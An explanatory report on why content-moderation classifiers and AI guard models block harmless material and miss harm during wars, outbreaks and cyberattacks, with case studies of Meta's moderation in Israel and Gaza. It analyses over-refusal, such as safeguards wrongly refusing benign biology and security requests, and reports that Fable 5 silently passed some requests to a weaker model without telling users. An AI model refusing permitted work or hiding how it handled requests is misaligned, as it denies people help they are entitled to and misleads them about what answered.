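# Why safety classifiers misfire during emergencies, and how to detect and correct it

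## How harm classifiers and refusals work, and what an emergency changes

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content or a request is to break a written rule. Social media companies run harm classifiers on posts to decide which ones to remove, hide or send to a human reviewer. Companies that offer AI assistants use the same kind of model, called a guard model, to check requests before they reach the assistant or answers before they reach the user. Developers also train the assistants themselves to refuse certain requests. Both kinds of training use past examples of harmful and harmless material. A war, an outbreak or a large cyberattack brings posts and questions that those examples don't cover, sometimes within hours.

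### A post on a platform

Suppose a resident of a shelled city posts a photograph of a wounded neighbour, with a caption that names the street. In the process Meta (2022) describes for Facebook and Instagram, a model first predicts whether the post is, for instance, hate speech or violent and graphic content. A separate system uses that prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to human reviewers, or leave it alone. When the model has low confidence, reviewers can make the final decision, and their decisions become training data. The technology acts directly on any new post that matches or nearly matches a known violation. This is fast, but it can wrongly act on a true headline that differs from a false one by only two words.

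The model documented in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns, as its prediction, a score for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, along with yes-or-no flags. Its violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. The photograph of the neighbour fits whether the resident posts it as evidence or a soldier posts it as a boast. A high score would be correct in both cases, but it would not determine whether the post should be removed.

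The system acts when the score reaches or exceeds a set threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who build on Gemini models, gives an example in which the prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.716, which Google's scale rates as medium. The developer in the example has chosen the strictest setting, which blocks anything rated low or above, so the filter blocks the answer. The most lenient blocking setting, which blocks only high ratings, would let the same answer through.

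Such a score measures how likely content is to be unsafe and is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, though a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. Some filters therefore compute a second score for severity. Operators can also set two cut-offs and send everything between them, the review band, to people. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests this kind of use by recommending category scores for filling human-review queues. Reviewers cannot work through a long queue in order of arrival, so Meta ranks its queue to put the potentially most harmful content first.

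### A request to an assistant

Suppose the network administrator of a hospital under ransomware attack asks an AI assistant how the malware spreads from one machine to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes the checks on such a request. A small, fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower guard model, called a safety reasoner, which classifies the assistant's response by type of threat and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. OpenAI uses the small classifier first because the safety reasoner needs too much time and computing power to check every conversation.

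OpenAI also trained Astra itself to refuse, so it may decline a request before any guard model blocks it. For biology, the company trains these refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

A flagged request does not always end in a refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, fallback is on by default in its own apps for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Some categories have no fallback, so those requests stay blocked. The classifiers cover everything the model takes in, including files and web search results, so the hospital administrator could phrase the question carefully and still trigger a block by attaching the malware's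 log.

A block can thus come from a platform's harm classifier, a guard model around an assistant, or the assistant's own trained refusal. Whoever repairs a false block needs to know which, because the remedies differ. An operator can change a guard model's threshold with a setting, but this does not change the assistant's trained behaviour. For example, the adjustable filters on Gemini 2.5 and later models are off by default because Google relies on the models' own safety training. A developer who still gets refusals with these defaults has no adjustable filter left to loosen.

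From outside, a guard model's block and a trained refusal often look the same. Both reach the developer's software with the same stop reason, "refusal", according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers. Another field names the classifier that fired, but it can be empty, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes as a normal and permanent value.

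Researchers who study assistants from outside usually have only the text of the answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how assistants treat people who defend computer systems, counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". On a sample of 200 answers, this method agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80% of the time, and it found more refusals than they did. Stock phrases also don't show which component withheld help. Fallback to a weaker model is even harder to count, because that model's answer may contain no such phrase. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Users learned of this from a 319-page safety document, and Anthropic made the practice more transparent after they complained.

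### Counting the errors

A false block is harmless content that the system removes, hides or refuses. A missed harm is harmful content, or a harmful request, that it lets through. When false blocks are common, critics call this over-blocking on platforms and over-refusal in assistants. The table shows how a classifier with one threshold sorts 10,000 invented items.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
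|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 198 (false blocks) | 278 |
| Let through | 20 (missed harms) | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of harmful items that the system catches, is 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of blocked items that are harmful, is 80 of 278, or 29%.

So about seven in ten blocks are wrong, even though the classifier blocks only 2% of harmless items and gets 97.8% of all items right. There are 99 harmless items for every harmful one, so the 2% of harmless items it blocks outnumber the 80% of harmful items it catches. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that blocked nothing would be right 99% of the time.

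Real platforms can achieve much higher precision than 29%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts global enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To reach 91% with the table's recall and base rate, the classifier could make only about 8 false blocks among 9,900 harmless items. But a global average can hide a temporary drop in precision in one country or language, which is where an emergency would show. Precision also doesn't measure missed harm, and a platform can raise it by acting only on the most obvious violations.

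AI companies publish less about the precision of their guard models in live use, but Anthropic's billing rules give some indication. As of September 2026, in categories where the company measures few false blocks, it charges for requests that its classifiers stop before any output. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that benign security work can trigger a cybersecurity block.

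Lowering the threshold catches more of the 100 harmful items but also blocks more of the 9,900 harmless ones. OpenAI scores its moderation model by averaging precision over all levels of recall, with 1 being perfect. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, so a developer who wants high recall on threats has to accept many more false blocks than one who wants high recall on sexual content.

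A classifier is calibrated if, of the items it scores at 0.8, about 80% are truly harmful. Calibration lets an operator estimate how many mistakes a threshold will cause, but it holds only for the kind of traffic on which it was checked. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes the assumption behind every deployed safety classifier as a bet that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the data used for calibration. When they don't, no error message appears, and the mistakes become visible only after people have labelled a sample of the new traffic, which can take days or weeks.

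### Three ways the world can move away from the training data

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of an item's content (X) and its correct label (Y), meaning how often each combination of the two occurs. Three kinds of shift matter for emergencies.

In an input shift, which the technical literature calls covariate shift, topics and words change but the correct label for any given item stays the same. During an outbreak, for example, thousands of people ask how long a new virus survives on a door handle. The question is as harmless as it was before the outbreak, but the classifier has seen very few like it. In symbols, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the chance that an item with given content is harmful, does not.

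In a base-rate shift, the share of harmful items, P(Y), changes, while the way harmful and harmless items each look, P(X|Y), stays the same. It is also called prior probability shift or label shift. After an earthquake, for example, fake charity appeals may rise from one post in a thousand to one in fifty but use the same wording as after the last earthquake. Meta estimates how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms and calls the figure prevalence. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the company attributed one increase to a spike in violations within a single month.

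In a rule shift, the correct label for the same words changes because meanings, facts or policy have changed. "The tap water in the city is safe to drink" is harmless on Monday, but if someone contaminates the reservoir on Tuesday, the same sentence can lead people to drink it and fall ill. This change in P(Y|X) is called concept shift or concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift, because the change happens outside anything the model could have learned and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in what counts as harmful.

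An operator who looks only at incoming posts may be unable to tell which kind of shift is under way. Suppose the share of posts scoring above 0.8 doubles overnight. Scammers may have become more active, or journalists may have started writing about scams in similar words. A lower threshold might be right if the cause is more fraud, but it would do damage if the cause is more reporting. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) formally states that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish a base-rate shift from an input shift from the data alone. To find out which has happened, somebody has to read and label a sample of the posts.

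### What an emergency changes at once

Outside emergencies, these shifts usually happen slowly. Meta says it adjusts its models and review teams to changing language and norms gradually and iteratively. An emergency can change six things together within a few days.

- Volume rises. If ten times as many harmless posts arrive and the classifier still blocks 2% of them, the 198 false blocks in the table become 1,980, and appeals grow with them.
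- Vocabulary changes: place names, weapons, drugs, the name of a virus or a piece of malware, new slang and new code words. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation model carries the date June 2026, but the tests in it use only datasets available in September 2024. Some simple classifiers are confidently wrong about unfamiliar material, as Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found when theirs passed 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as benign.
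- Different people ask. Questions about malware that used to come from specialists and criminals now come from hospital staff. Developers do adjust their systems to the user: OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts flagged as potentially high-risk, and approved security defenders get a looser one. The gap is wide. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that call for a working demonstration of a security flaw under ordinary access, and 92% under the programme for approved defenders. An administrator who had no reason to apply before the attack starts it with ordinary access.
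- The rules change, because a government bans the publication of troop positions, a health agency revises its advice, or a platform writes a temporary exception. The classifier goes on applying the old rule until someone alters it.
- Fewer reviewers may be available. An outbreak can close their offices, and a war can drive the speakers of the relevant language from their homes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) keeps people in charge of the most complex, high-impact decisions, and an emergency produces more of those. At the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*, the company is handing repetitive review of graphic content to AI systems.
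- Each kind of error costs something different from before. A false block on an evacuation notice can cost lives, where a false block on a holiday photograph costs a little annoyance. A missed harm can cost more too, if the post gives away a shelter's location or the answer helps an attacker who is already inside a hospital's network.

The last change most affects systems with a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Bricken and colleagues call Fable 5's safeguards deliberately conservative and say that benign technical work sometimes triggers them. OpenAI gave a similar warning before Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company said the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work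 unrelated to cybersecurity.

The biosecurity group SecureBio measured both sides of this tradeoff in Astra. With safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model. It allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%, so the rate of false blocks rose from about 1% to nearly 5%. A developer may reasonably accept that rate in normal times, when a wrongly blocked biologist can wait or look elsewhere. In the first week of an outbreak, many more people send benign biology requests, and some of them need answers right away.

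## Why new events and new words cause errors

The three kinds of shift describe how the world moves away from the training data. At least six mechanisms can then cause a particular post to get the wrong score, making some scores too low and others too high. A classifier can miss abuse that uses an invented slur, and it can lead a platform to remove a mourner's post because the post names a town that used to appear mainly in propaganda. An operator who concludes only that the classifier is out of date, and lowers the threshold, will catch more abuse but also remove more mourners' posts.

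### Words absent from the training data

The simplest classifiers work from a fixed list of words, each with a weight that reflects past decisions. A word outside the list adds nothing to the score, so a comment passes if its only abusive part is a new word. Larger language models split an unfamiliar word into fragments, which may or may not carry its meaning.

Wars produce new words quickly. *SLURG* (2025), a study of online argument about the Russia-Ukraine war, records "ruZZian", which uses the Z painted on Russian military vehicles, and "putler", a distortion of the Russian president's name. A word-list filter trained on "Russian" and "Putin" has no weight for either new spelling. New place names, new drug names and misspellings meant to evade a filter cause the same problem.

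*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) compared classifiers trained with and without recent comments, over a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The study used 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had read every comment and rejected about 6.5% of them. The researchers trained two classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. One was trained only on comments from before that period. The other was trained on comments from all 20 months, excluding the test comments, so about a third of its training data was recent.

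The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, with 1 being perfect.

| Test month (2020) | Older training data only | Data from the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

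The gap widened sharply in March, when pandemic vocabulary came into use. "Corona" occurred 123 times in January and February and 3,019 times in March and April. Other new words included *Maskenpflicht* (mask mandate) and *Hamsterkauf* (panic buying). Both classifiers relied on counts of frequent words and word pairs, and the one trained on older data had no examples of these words.

The gap is a better measure of stale training data than the first column alone, because the other classifier got worse too. Most of its data was also old, and the spring comments may have been harder to judge. The published scores appear to average results for acceptable and abusive comments, so they don't show whether the classifiers missed more abuse or blocked more harmless comments.

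In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues cut the 20 months into five blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when a classifier was tested on later comments, but little or not at all on earlier ones. Words missing from the training data would explain this difference. Newer data covered much of the older vocabulary because commenters in 2020 still mentioned the stories of 2019, but comments from early 2019 didn't discuss lockdowns.

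A new word can also change a classifier's judgment when the word has nothing to do with harm. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. The sentences in each pair meant the same, but one contained a word coined or given a new sense in recent years, such as "doomscrolling". A robust model should label both alike. Six models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, and the worst, FLAN-T5-large, did so in 16%. These changes can go in either direction, so a harmless new word can cause a false block by making a sentence look strange. New words that carry the harm themselves mainly cause classifiers to miss it.

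### Topics and names that become triggers

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that often accompanied harm in the training data but didn't cause it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, gives the terms "chlorine gas", "malware", "suicide" and "firearm" as typical cases. If almost every training example containing such a term is harmful, a model can do well in training by reacting to the term and ignoring the writer's purpose. After a leak at a chemical plant, people nearby ask whether chlorine gas sinks or rises and which floor is safest. Because their questions contain "chlorine gas", the model wrongly blocks more questions about the emergency.

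News, grief and condemnation are especially prone to these errors because their writers have to name the thing they are writing about. Linguists distinguish using a word, as a bigot uses a slur, from mentioning it, as someone does when quoting the slur to object to it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tests whether language models make this distinction when they classify replies that oppose hate speech or misinformation. Instructions that taught the distinction through worked examples and step-by-step reasoning cut false blocks of such replies by 78% for hate speech and 73% for misinformation, but the models then caught somewhat less real harm. For target groups where the model blocked more of the opposing replies, it also caught more of the genuine hate. A shortcut would produce this pattern, because reacting to a group's name would increase both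 kinds of blocking.

*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a similar confusion in another guard model between mentioning a sensitive subject and endorsing harm. The model flagged harmless prompts that used "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively, and even some questions about family gatherings. But many of its apparent false blocks were on prompts about lethal methods or covert poisoning, where the benchmark's "harmless" label was debatable. Such tests can therefore overcount false blocks.

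Trained refusals can depend on harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful requests from an assistant's safety training, removes the explicitly harmful words, and calls what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a request to explain step by step how to spread ransomware through a hospital network might leave "explain step by step" and "through a hospital network". In the internal representations of the small open models that the paper examines, the harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests they answered. A hospital administrator who avoids the word "ransomware" may therefore still get a refusal.

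### Old words with new meanings

A classifier may have plenty of examples of a word or symbol and still give it the wrong weight, because all the examples come from before its meaning changed. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a letter Z on a car window had no political meaning. During the war it became a sign of support for the Russian side, and people then used the same letter mockingly in "ruZZian". Di Bonaventura and colleagues note a similar change in Britain, where "gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult.

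When a harmless word becomes abusive, a classifier at first misses the abuse. Once somebody notices and adds the word to a blocklist, the filter can block harmless posts too, because the old meaning usually survives. For example, blocking "curry" outright because of its hateful sense would also remove many recipes. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English words that gained a hateful sense and kept a harmless one, including "curry", "snowflake", "ratchet" and "scab". The researchers began with 21,263 entries from existing word lists and looked for evidence of use in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

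HALTT is a word list and doesn't test any classifier. It also can't show how fast a meaning changes, since the two collections are 37 years apart and the old newspapers rarely printed abuse. A word had to occur at least four times in both collections to be included, which rules out words coined during a recent emergency.

The best evidence on how classifiers handle a word with two meanings comes from slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the affected community had judged how it was used. The systems' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

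One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test was partly unfair because WildGuard was designed to check conversations with AI assistants, not standalone posts. But Llama Guard 3 also largely put reclaimed and hateful uses in the same category, hate. For one of the slurs, OpenAI's moderation model made both kinds of error, giving many derogatory posts a hate score near zero and some reclaimed posts raised scores.

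The information a classifier needs is often outside the post. Telling an insult from a greeting can require knowing the speaker or their community, and a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have that information. Similarly, during a war, one side may name a weapon or a battle to boast and the other to mourn.

### A sudden crowd of harmless users

A classifier can learn an association that is accurate in normal times but wrong in an emergency. Suppose one in five questions about a certain toxin normally comes from someone with bad intentions, and a guard model correctly gives these questions a score of 0.2. After a factory accident releases the toxin, thousands of residents ask about it. Only one question in 500 may now be malicious, but the model still gives a score of 0.2 because the wording is the same. If the developer had set a low blocking threshold for this topic as a safety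 margin, nearly everyone the model blocks is now a resident.

This differs from a shortcut because the model learned a real pattern, so better training on the old data wouldn't have removed the error. If the topic is a small part of all traffic, the overall base rate may hardly move, and a dashboard with only totals may not show the change.

There is little direct evidence on sudden crowds, and the closest study is older and concerns a slower change. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained AlBERTo, an Italian language model, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, most of them on topics such as immigration and Islam. They then tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019. Over these months, the share of tweets that were hateful fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. AlBERTo's recall, the share of hateful tweets it caught,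 rose from 54% to 71%, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 60% to 22%.

Most of that fall in precision comes from the changed mix of hateful and harmless tweets. The published figures imply that AlBERTo wrongly flagged about 17% of harmless tweets in September and about 24% in February. If that rate had stayed at 17%, precision would still have dropped to about 28%. The remaining drop suggests that the harmless tweets had also become more similar to the hateful ones in the training data.

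The age of the training data did matter. When Florio and colleagues trained the same model on the preceding five months, its precision on the February tweets was 36%, though its recall was lower, at 54%. They also suspect that the annotators, who worked with examples from earlier years, labelled the last samples inconsistently, so some of the change in the share of hateful tweets may come from the labels and not from what people wrote.

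### Rules and facts that change

A classifier that has learned its training labels correctly will still make errors if those labels become wrong. This can happen even when what readers write stays the same. Justen and colleagues give two examples from newspaper comments: a new law against hate speech takes effect, or a manager decides that moderators should restrict fewer comments.

Facts can change too. Suppose a health agency advises the public against wearing masks in the first week of an outbreak and reverses its advice in the third. A misinformation classifier trained on labels from the first week will still flag posts that recommend masks, even though those posts are now correct, and will let through posts that repeat the old advice. If the operator tests it on data from the first week, its accuracy will appear unchanged.

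Assistants have the same weakness in their general knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which measures where models' knowledge ends, describes a model that gave health guidance without expressing any doubt, although its thresholds were outdated and less protective than the current ones. Several models had more than one partial cutoff date, possibly from different stages of training, so a model may not know everything up to its published cutoff. An assistant that judges other people's claims can also rely on outdated knowledge and call a new finding false.

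Many newer systems read the policy as text each time they classify something, so in principle an operator can change a rule within minutes by editing a paragraph. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested whether models follow such edits. They wrote four sets of rules for four settings, such as shopping reviews and the live chat of a video-game tournament. Each set forbade a few kinds of behaviour and allowed everything else. They then had more than 20 language models judge 2,000 texts under each set.

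The models did worst where the rules allowed language that sounds offensive. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on shopping reviews and 0.51 on tournament chat, where the rules permitted general insults. Dong and colleagues think the models may have reacted more to how offensive the words sounded than to the rule. The results fit this explanation, but the shopping rules also forbid all insults, the most common violation in the data, so more flags there were bound to be right. The comparison also relies on labels that came largely from three other language models, with people settling the disagreements. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average F1 by only 0.03.

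A written exception can also lower the scores of posts it was not meant to cover. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The line lowered the scores of reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average, but it also lowered those of hateful posts by 0.06. Raising the threshold would have had much the same effect. An operator who writes an exception for, say, war reporting should therefore check whether propaganda now gets lower scores too.

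An outdated classifier produces false blocks when a rule becomes looser and misses harm when a rule becomes stricter. In an emergency, both can happen in the same week.

### High confidence on unfamiliar input

A typical classifier can only judge an item harmful or harmless. It has no way to report that the item resembles nothing in its training data. An unusual item can therefore land far from the boundary between the two categories and get an extreme score, even though the classifier has no basis to judge it. This makes errors more damaging, because a middling score would have put the item in the review band, where a person would decide. The simple classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested made confident errors of this kind.

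Overconfidence is common even on familiar kinds of material. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models tested were overconfident, but they erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. An overall calibration figure would hide this difference, and harmless items are the ones that become more common in an emergency.

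Hu corrected much of the overconfidence by rescaling each model's scores with a single number, which made the average calibration error 2.8 to 6 times smaller. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the items, so a strange post that was ranked among the most certain still is afterwards. Purpose-built guard models were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several of them missed more harm outside the categories that their documentation covers, where a new kind of harm is likely to fall.

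Even accurate guard models can make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the wrong decisions that guard models make with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate models in its comparison but still made substantially more of these errors than the paper's own model. Scores can also be unstable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested how Llama Guard 3 rates replies that express agreement and found that a change in wording could move the score by up to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

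Guard models that reason before they answer can be hard to adjust by changing the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were practically zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would change almost nothing. The model kept about a tenth of its recall when it was allowed to block only 1% of harmless items. A version that gave a label without reasoning had scores that closely tracked its accuracy.

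A classifier can make either kind of error with high confidence. This makes the other five mechanisms harder to notice, because the wrong decisions go through automatically and the review queue looks normal.

### Have larger models reduced the problem?

Larger models handle new words better in some respects. They know far more words and can often work out an unfamiliar one from its parts or the sentence around it. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) gave GPT-4 posts with semi-coded slurs for Muslims, most of them distorted spellings that a word list could easily miss. GPT-4 classified the posts as hateful, but it missed "abdul", which the human annotators recognised as a slur, probably because it read the word as the name of the person addressed. An ordinary name used as an insult gives the model fewer clues than an invented spelling that already looks like one.

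*Hatevolution* also tested the 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, to see how performance changed by year. Larger versions of a model generally did better. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, and most other models declined too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on older associations between words and so failed to recognise newer ones.

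For GPT-4o, however, the published scores suggest that most of the apparent decline came from a drop in the share of hateful posts, and the rest from over-blocking. The smallest FLAN-T5 model labeled every post harmless, so its score can be used to calculate that share, which was about half in 2017 and about 29% in 2022. F1 falls when harmful posts become rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same. Given those shares, GPT-4o caught roughly four in five hateful posts in both years, while the proportion of harmless posts it wrongly blocked rose from about 31% to 36%. These are rough estimates. GPT-4o's training data also run to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so the test can't show how it would treat a word newer than its training data.

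Larger models weren't consistently more stable when a new word replaced an old one. GPT-4o changed its label in 9% of the sentence pairs, more than several much smaller models did. The large version of FLAN-Alpaca changed 4% of its labels, and the extra-large version changed 14%. Part of the reason is that some small models label nearly everything harmless, so their labels rarely change. A low rate of label changes is therefore a good sign only if the model also detects harm.

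More recent models show similar limits. In tests by Dong and colleagues, even the leading models, including GPT-5, did notably worse under changing rules than under fixed ones. When Franzese and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to pick out words that had turned hateful, the lists from any two runs overlapped by only about 20%. They had to combine ten runs from each of two models to get a usable result. An operator who asks a model only once for the new slurs in a conflict will probably get an incomplete list.

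Live web search could in principle supply new facts and words. When Dong and colleagues gave one model, Kimi K2, access to search, its F1 for identifying violations rose by 0.03, but it took much longer to answer. Their texts didn't depend on recent news, so this result is weak evidence of what search could do in the first days of an outbreak.

All of these models are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, which may do better. But a weaker model often makes the first decision. GPT-6 Astra uses a small, fast classifier for this, and a platform that must score every post has even more reason to use small models. Larger models also lack information that isn't in the text, such as who is speaking or which rule came into force this morning.

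### Telling the causes apart

The table lists the signs of each mechanism. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and an update to the underlying model can produce similar signs even when events and language have not changed. The signs are therefore most useful for deciding which posts or requests to read and label first.

| Mechanism | Which error rises | What an operator would see |
|---|---|---|
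| Words absent from training | Mostly missed harm | User reports rise but automatic flags don't. The reported posts have low scores and share a new word or spelling. |
| A name or topic as a trigger | False blocks | Flags cluster on one name, and many hit journalists, mourners or critics. Scores drop when a tester swaps the name for a neutral one. |
| Old words with new meanings | Missed harm at first, then false blocks if someone adds the word to a blocklist | Reviewers disagree about the same word, and those who know the community or the conflict label it differently from the rest. |
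| A sudden crowd of harmless users | False blocks | Traffic on one topic jumps, and many of the senders have never asked about it before. Precision on that topic falls while recall holds steady. |
| Changed rules or facts | False blocks if the rule loosens, missed harm if it tightens | Successful appeals or user reports jump after a particular date. Results on the old test set stay good. |
| High confidence on unfamiliar input | Either | The review queue looks normal, but a random sample of automatic decisions contains many errors with extreme scores. |

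## What social media platforms wrongly blocked and missed in past emergencies

Platforms rarely publish how often their harm classifiers err in a given country or week. Most of what outsiders know about moderation errors in past emergencies comes from commissioned reviews, appeals, leaked documents and complaints that campaigners collected. This evidence can show what happened to particular posts, and often why, but it seldom gives an error rate. The fullest record covers Meta during two rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups.

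### Israel and Gaza, May 2021

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket fire on Israel and airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts about these events. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent investigation, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR interviewed staff and users, examined internal data and individual removals, and published its findings in September 2022.

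During the fighting, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so a threat in Hebrew was more likely than the same threat in Arabic to stay up until a user reported it. BSR found that Meta's systems proactively flagged Arabic content at significantly higher rates than Hebrew content. It attributed much of the gap to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rule against praising or supporting organisations on its list of dangerous groups. The list draws on American terrorism designations and includes Hamas, which governed Gaza. The rule made no exception for praising what Hamas did as a government.

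A higher flagging rate for Arabic posts would be appropriate if a larger share of them broke the rules, and BSR had no data on that share in either language. But BSR also found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. BSR published no figures for the size of this difference because the data Meta had shared weren't reliable enough for formal disclosure.

The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the human reviewers who labeled the training data often didn't know it. When they misread a Palestinian idiom as a threat, the mistake became a training example. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect, so human review could repeat the classifier's error. Hebrew reviewers were much more likely to know both the language and the local context.

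These weaknesses mattered more as Meta's caseload grew, reaching as much as ten times its usual level on peak days. The company didn't have enough reviewers for either language, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting.

One of the worst errors came from a blocklist. A contractor's employee added "#AlAqsa" to the hashtags that Meta hides from search results, after copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Palestinians were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on May 7. Because of the shared name, Meta hid the hashtag just when many more people had an innocent reason to use it.

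Wrong removals also had lasting effects because Meta records strikes against accounts for many kinds of violations, and strikes can restrict what an account may do and how many people see its posts. A successful appeal cancels the strike, but users who didn't appeal a wrong removal kept theirs. BSR considered this especially serious for journalists and activists, who needed to reach an audience during the fighting.

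Meta also left harmful posts up in both Arabic and Hebrew. BSR found incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas that Meta hadn't removed, and concluded that Meta missed more in Hebrew, mainly because it had no Hebrew classifier. BSR based this conclusion on internal interviews and documents, since Meta didn't measure how much harmful content it missed. Meta also didn't count antisemitic posts separately from other hate speech, so it couldn't tell whether they had increased.

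### October 2023: lower thresholds for a whole region

By September 2023, Meta had told the Oversight Board that it had a working Hebrew classifier, according to *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023). On October 7, Hamas attacked Israel, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Within three days of the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Arabic and Hebrew, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content*. That total includes an unknown number of mistakes.

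Meta also lowered how certain its systems had to be before they hid a comment on Instagram. A December 2023 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, quoting the Wall Street Journal, gives the figures. The normal threshold for hiding a hostile comment was 80%. After the attack, Meta cut it to 40% across much of the Middle East. Shtaya lists the places affected as Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Soon afterwards, Meta cut the threshold further, to 25%, but only for comments from the Palestinian territories.

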